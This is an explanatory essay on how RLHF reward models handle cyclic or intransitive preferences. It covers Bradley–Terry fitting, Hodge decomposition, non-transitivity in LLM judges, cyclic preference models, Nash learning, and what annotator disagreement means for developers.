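Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. Suppose a user asks about back pain and the chatbot drafts a brief response (A), a reassuring one (B) and a thorough one (C). People called annotators see two responses at a time and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

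If most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can match their choices, for the same reason that no utility function can represent Mr. S.'s preferences. Training the reward model still produces scores, and the chatbot learns from them.

### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, though it takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a positive strength, s, and assumes that responses win in proportion to their strengths:

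P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1. The odds are always the ratio of the two strengths, and taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference. If we call the logarithm of a response's strength its score, r, then:

ln(odds that A beats B) = r(A) − r(B)

The left side is the "log-odds". It is 0 when A wins half the time, about 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%, and it is negative when A usually loses. Solving for the probability gives the form that reward models use:

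P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Fang and colleagues describe another way to derive this formula. Suppose an annotator's impression of each response is its score plus a random error, and the annotator picks whichever response makes the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are the ones the formula gives.

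Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

### When can scores match the data?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around a loop always cancel:

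(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

So scores can match the annotators' choices only if the observed log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this condition is also sufficient if comparisons connect all the responses. To find the scores, we give one response a score of zero and add up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to each of the others. Because every loop sums to zero, every chain to a given response gives the same score.

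A majority cycle always breaks this condition, because all its log-odds are positive. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the log-odds sum to 1.22. But choices can also break the condition without forming a cycle. Bob's adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. The log-odds around the loop are 2.20 + 2.20 − 0.85 = 3.55, although the adviser's majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

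A dataset with only one pair of responses per question has no cycles among responses to the same question, but styles of response can still form a cycle across questions. Annotators might tend to choose brief responses over reassuring ones, reassuring over thorough, and thorough over brief. A reward model that scored the three styles consistently could not match all three tendencies.

### What the best fit does with a cycle

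Suppose we raise A's score slightly. A's predicted chance of winning rises in all its comparisons, which lowers the loss where A won and raises it where A lost. These effects cancel exactly when the model predicts as many wins for A as A actually had. The same holds for every response, so the best fit always matches each response's total wins, even when it gets individual pairs wrong.

If annotators compare every pair equally often, a response with more wins therefore has a higher score. In the 60% cycle, each response wins 60% of its comparisons with one rival and 40% with the other, so all three have the same number of wins and the same score. The scores would also be equal if each response beat the next 90% of the time, or if the annotators chose at random, so we can't tell from the scores whether the annotators had strong cyclic preferences or none at all.

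RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving the chatbot too far from how it behaved before. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that, with this penalty, the ideal result multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score. Responses with equal scores therefore keep their original proportions. If the chatbot gave the brief response seven times as often as the thorough one before training, it would still do so afterwards, even though most annotators preferred the thorough one.

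An uneven cycle gives a more surprising result. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60%, and C beats A 60%. Adding up each response's win rates gives:

- A: 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3
- C: 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0
- B: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7

The fitted scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. They produce these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
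| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The fit ranks the responses A > C > B, which reverses two of the three majorities. Every ranking reverses at least one, but A > B > C and C > A > B would each reverse only one. The large majority for A over B raises A's total and lowers B's, which puts A above C and B below it.

Ranking by total wins is a respectable voting rule, so the result isn't absurd. But the reward model outputs only three scores, which don't show that most annotators disagreed with two of the comparisons the scores imply.

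### Separating the scores from the cycle

A method called the Hodge decomposition splits the log-odds of each pair into a part that scores can explain and a part that they can't. With three responses and equal numbers of comparisons, the calculation is short. The cyclic part of each pair is the average log-odds around the loop, and the score part is whatever remains. For the uneven cycle, with rounded figures:

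| Comparison | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The score part sums to zero around the loop, and scores of 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B reproduce this part exactly. The cyclic part is like rock–paper–scissors, with each response beating the next by the same amount. In the even 60% cycle, the score part is zero, so only the cyclic part remains.

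The cyclic part of the data can vary in more ways when there are more responses. Five responses make ten pairs, but only four differences between their scores can vary independently, so the data can depart from any set of scores in six independent ways.

These scores have the same order as the fitted ones but are larger, because the fit matches numbers of wins and the decomposition matches log-odds. Xing proves that the two sets of scores are nearly equal when all the choice probabilities are close to 50%. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, warn that an ordinary fit to win-or-lose data may not recover the score part, even when the comparisons are balanced.

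Xing measured the cyclic part in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between responses from two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. If a Bradley–Terry model described the voters perfectly, random variation would still produce a cyclic part of 2.5% on average, and one of at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

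So scores alone probably can't fully explain these votes, but they come close. No loop of three models stood out, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model (p = 0.06). The votes also combine many people and questions, so they don't show that any one voter had cyclic preferences.

### Which pairs do annotators compare?

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training minimises the average mismatch between predicted and actual choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. When no set of scores can match every pair, the model therefore favours accuracy on the pairs that annotators compare most, at the expense of others. If the scores can match every pair, the frequency of each comparison makes no difference with enough data.

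In the uneven cycle, this can change which response comes first. Suppose annotators compare C with A more often than they compare each of the other two pairs, while every win rate stays the same. If they compare C with A two and a half times as often, the two responses get equal scores. Beyond that, C comes first, because the fit gives more weight to C's 60% win rate against A.

Nobody's preferences have changed, and adding annotators would not fix the problem if they compared the pairs in the same proportions. Those proportions may depend on something irrelevant, such as which drafts the chatbot writes most often. A developer can reweight the pairs to see whether the ranking changes.

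### Where the cycles come from

According to Okahara and colleagues, a common explanation for cycles in earlier research is that the comparisons mix several transitive rankings or several attributes. For RLHF, it matters a great deal whether this mixture is among people or within one person.

Suppose three annotators have these rankings:

- Priya: A, B, C
- Luis: B, C, A
- Mei: C, A, B

As with Condorcet's voters, each response in the loop beats the next by two votes to one. All three annotators have a clear favourite, and none of them is irrational. Yet the reward model gives the responses equal scores, just as it would if the annotators had no preference among them.

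Disagreement can also disappear from the data without leaving a cycle. If half the annotators rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A. The natural compromise would be B in the first group and C in the second, since each is everyone's second choice, but the pairwise totals are identical. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot in general identify the mix of annotators, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

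A single annotator can produce similar data by making mistakes or by switching criteria, as Jim's adviser did. Even simple mistakes create a cyclic part. If someone ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst but picks wrongly 10% of the time on every pair, the log-odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 2.20, rather than zero. The fit still ranks the responses correctly, so a cyclic part does not always do harm, and it doesn't prove that the annotator has cyclic preferences.

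Xing is more concerned about annotators who notice some differences more easily than others. In his model, the log-odds that an annotator picks one response over another are the real difference in value multiplied by the annotator's attention to that pair, plus a default tendency such as favouring longer responses. Suppose A is best, B is second and C is worst, and the annotator has no default tendency. B's advantage over C is obvious, so the annotator picks B 88% of the time. A's advantages over B and C are harder to spot, perhaps because they depend on a medical detail, so the annotator picks A over each only 60% of the time.

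Every majority is correct, but the reward model ranks B first because B has the most total wins (0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, against 1.20 for A). This is worrying because the most important differences between responses may also be the hardest to see. However, low attention alone can't reverse a majority, so a majority cycle in this model also requires a default tendency.

More data of the same kind would not help, because a 60% majority can mean either a small difference that is easy to notice or a large one that is hard to notice. Xing suggests recording how long annotators take. He reanalysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, and the response time gave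 a little. Judging angles is much simpler than judging medical advice, so this is only weak evidence of what response times might add to RLHF.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to compare responses, because human annotators are slow and expensive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges on AlpacaEval, which ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their responses to a fixed baseline model's. They asked each judge to compare every pair twice in each order and averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models' responses violated transitivity.

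| Difference in quality between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One well ahead of two similar models | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar models well ahead of one | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo are close to the 25% expected from random choices. On more than 96% of the instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of the model's three preferences. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, but it still violated transitivity on some instructions where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may use different criteria for different pairs when the responses are similar in quality. Both judges date from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

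These violations affected the benchmark's results. The researchers ranked 20 models by their win rates against a baseline, and repeated the ranking with each model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. This measure is strict, since two closely matched models that swap places count as two changes. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the models contained no majority cycles when averaged over all the instructions, but the baseline still mattered because the sizes of the win rates were inconsistent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo rated its own responses level with GPT-4o's, but it preferred its own to Claude 3 Opus's 72% of the time and GPT-4o's to Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time.

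Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This doesn't represent cycles, but it stops a single baseline from deciding the ranking. On one measure, they report that agreement with the human votes in Chatbot Arena rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, this means that the judge's ranking and the human ranking ordered 13 of the 190 pairs differently, down from 17. Correcting for the judge's preference for longer responses had already reduced the number from 35 to 17 with the fixed baseline, so at least on this benchmark, length bias distorted the ranking more than intransitivity did.

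Asking the judge to reason step by step and letting it declare ties each made its preferences less transitive, though step-by-step reasoning did reduce its sensitivity to order. Allowing ties made it more sensitive to order and may have created more ways to violate transitivity, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

### Deleting loops and training for consistency

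*ELSPR* (2025) presents a way to find comparisons that create loops and delete them before training a judge. The method removed about 20% of the training data. In its developers' tests, the share of responses in a loop fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with human judgments rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Rates above 50% aren't directly comparable with the much lower rates of Xu and colleagues, because they measure the share of responses that are part of some loop, not the share of groups of three that form a cycle. Suppose a judge's choices among ten responses follow a single ranking, except that it prefers the last to the first. All ten responses are then part of a loop, so the first measure is 100%, but only eight of the 120 possible groups of three form a cycle, so the second is less than 7%.

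Another approach, REPAIR, aims to make a model's judgments more consistent. One way to do this is to estimate a ranking from the noisy comparisons and then train the model on every comparison that the ranking implies. Like the penalties that Andrews proposed, this can make choices more coherent without making them better, since a model that always picked the longer response would also have transitive preferences.

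The small gain in human agreement from *ELSPR* fits this concern. Removing inconsistent comparisons removes some mistakes, but it misses the ones a judge makes consistently, because those never create a cycle.

### Learning the cycle instead

A general preference model can represent the cycle because it gives each response a position in space instead of a score. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one response beats another depend on the angle from one to the other. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with the same probability.

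Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of this design in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than all three responses in the cycle. On a circle, D beats only the points less than half a turn ahead of it. Three points that beat each other in a cycle never all fit within half a circle, so D cannot beat them all. Adding dimensions allows some arrangements of this kind, but the paper proves that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every cycle.

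Their alternative, published in May 2026, adds an ordinary score to the position:

log-odds = difference in scores + cyclic term

The combined model has one component for each part of the Hodge decomposition. A high enough score lets D beat everything in the cycle. In tests on artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others, the combined model learned both patterns, but the two-dimensional version of the general preference model did not learn the cycle.

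Huang and colleagues also tested the method on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick out good responses:

| Underlying language model | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The gains over the best alternative are 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points, and there is little reason to attribute them to cycles. Most of the benchmark asks for responses that are correct, safe or faithful to instructions, and a single score can express all of these. The researchers also found that the positions were not centred as their theory requires, so the cyclic term may have learned some of the ordinary ranking. In one configuration, removing a constraint the theory requires raised the Llama score to 71.25%, above the full method. The extra flexibility may have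 helped for reasons unrelated to intransitivity.

### Choosing a response when none is best

Even a model that predicts a cycle perfectly doesn't determine which response the chatbot should give. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, treats that choice as a game in which two chatbots each produce a response and the one whose response annotators prefer wins. Raheja and Pochhi define the aim as a chatbot that wins at least half the time against any other.

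Take the even 60% cycle, and suppose the chatbot gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. A rival that always gave C would beat A 60% of the time, lose to B 60% of the time and tie with C, so its overall win rate would be:

0.5 + 0.1(a − b)

To keep this at or below one half, a must be no larger than b. By the same reasoning about rivals that always give A or B, b must be no larger than c, and c no larger than a. The three must therefore be equal, and the chatbot gives each response a third of the time.

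In the solution to the uneven cycle, the chatbot gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B a sixth of the time each. The reward model ranked A first because A beats B by such a wide margin, but in this game a sensible rival rarely gives B, so beating it helps little. In Xing's example, where A beats both B and C 60% of the time, Nash learning always gives A, although the reward model ranks B first.

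Huang and colleagues used a training method that moves towards this kind of solution, and compared different sources of preferences for it. With preferences learned by a Gemma 2B model, the resulting chatbot won 46.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark with both their combined model and their new training schedule. It won 40.9% with Bradley–Terry preferences and the standard schedule. These are again the developers' own results, and a GPT model judged the comparisons, so any bias in its preferences could affect them.

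Nash learning resolves cycles without solving the wider problem of disagreement. If Priya, Luis and Mei all use the chatbot, randomising gives each of them their favourite response a third of the time, which seems fair. But if A and B are the only options and 60% of annotators prefer A, Nash learning without a penalty for drift always gives A, and the other 40% never get the response they prefer.

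### When is it right to remove a cycle?

A developer loses nothing by removing a cycle that comes from the order in which a judge saw the responses. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results is usually better than deleting the comparison, because the average keeps whatever the judge noticed about the content. If a cycle comes from human slips, the remedy is to repeat the comparisons. It would be a mistake for the reward model to learn either kind of cycle, because it would be learning noise.

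The same treatment would be harmful with Priya, Luis and Mei. Suppose a filter breaks their loop by deleting the comparisons of C with A. The remaining comparisons favour A over B and B over C, which is Priya's ranking. The reward model then puts A first, although Luis and Mei both prefer C to A. Deleting the comparisons of A with B would have produced Luis's ranking instead, and deleting those of B with C would have produced Mei's. The data would look cleaner in each case, but the choice of which comparisons to delete would have settled a disagreement between people.

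Developers can avoid this by recording who made each comparison. If each annotator's choices fit a ranking and only the combined choices form a cycle, the cycle comes from disagreement between annotators. The chatbot could then learn to give brief responses to people like Priya and thorough ones to people like Mei, which would serve them better than either a single ranking or a random choice. Some questions, such as how cautious to be about dangerous requests, need one policy for everyone. Developers then have to choose a way of combining people's views, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method of ranking has every property we might want. Developers who use a Bradley–Terry model have already chosen a method, since the model ranks by total wins when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

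Cycles in one careful annotator's choices are harder to interpret. Suppose Mei ignores small differences in length but not large ones, much as Fred did with prices, and she repeats the same cycle a week later. Deleting one of her choices would hide that she cares about both length and thoroughness and hasn't decided how to weigh them. The developer could show her all three responses together, let her say that none is better, and ask her to rate length and thoroughness separately. If she then ranks the responses, she has resolved the conflict herself, and the developer can use her ranking. Otherwise, the developer can still learn what she values from her separate ratings, without training the reward model on an overall preference she hasn't formed.
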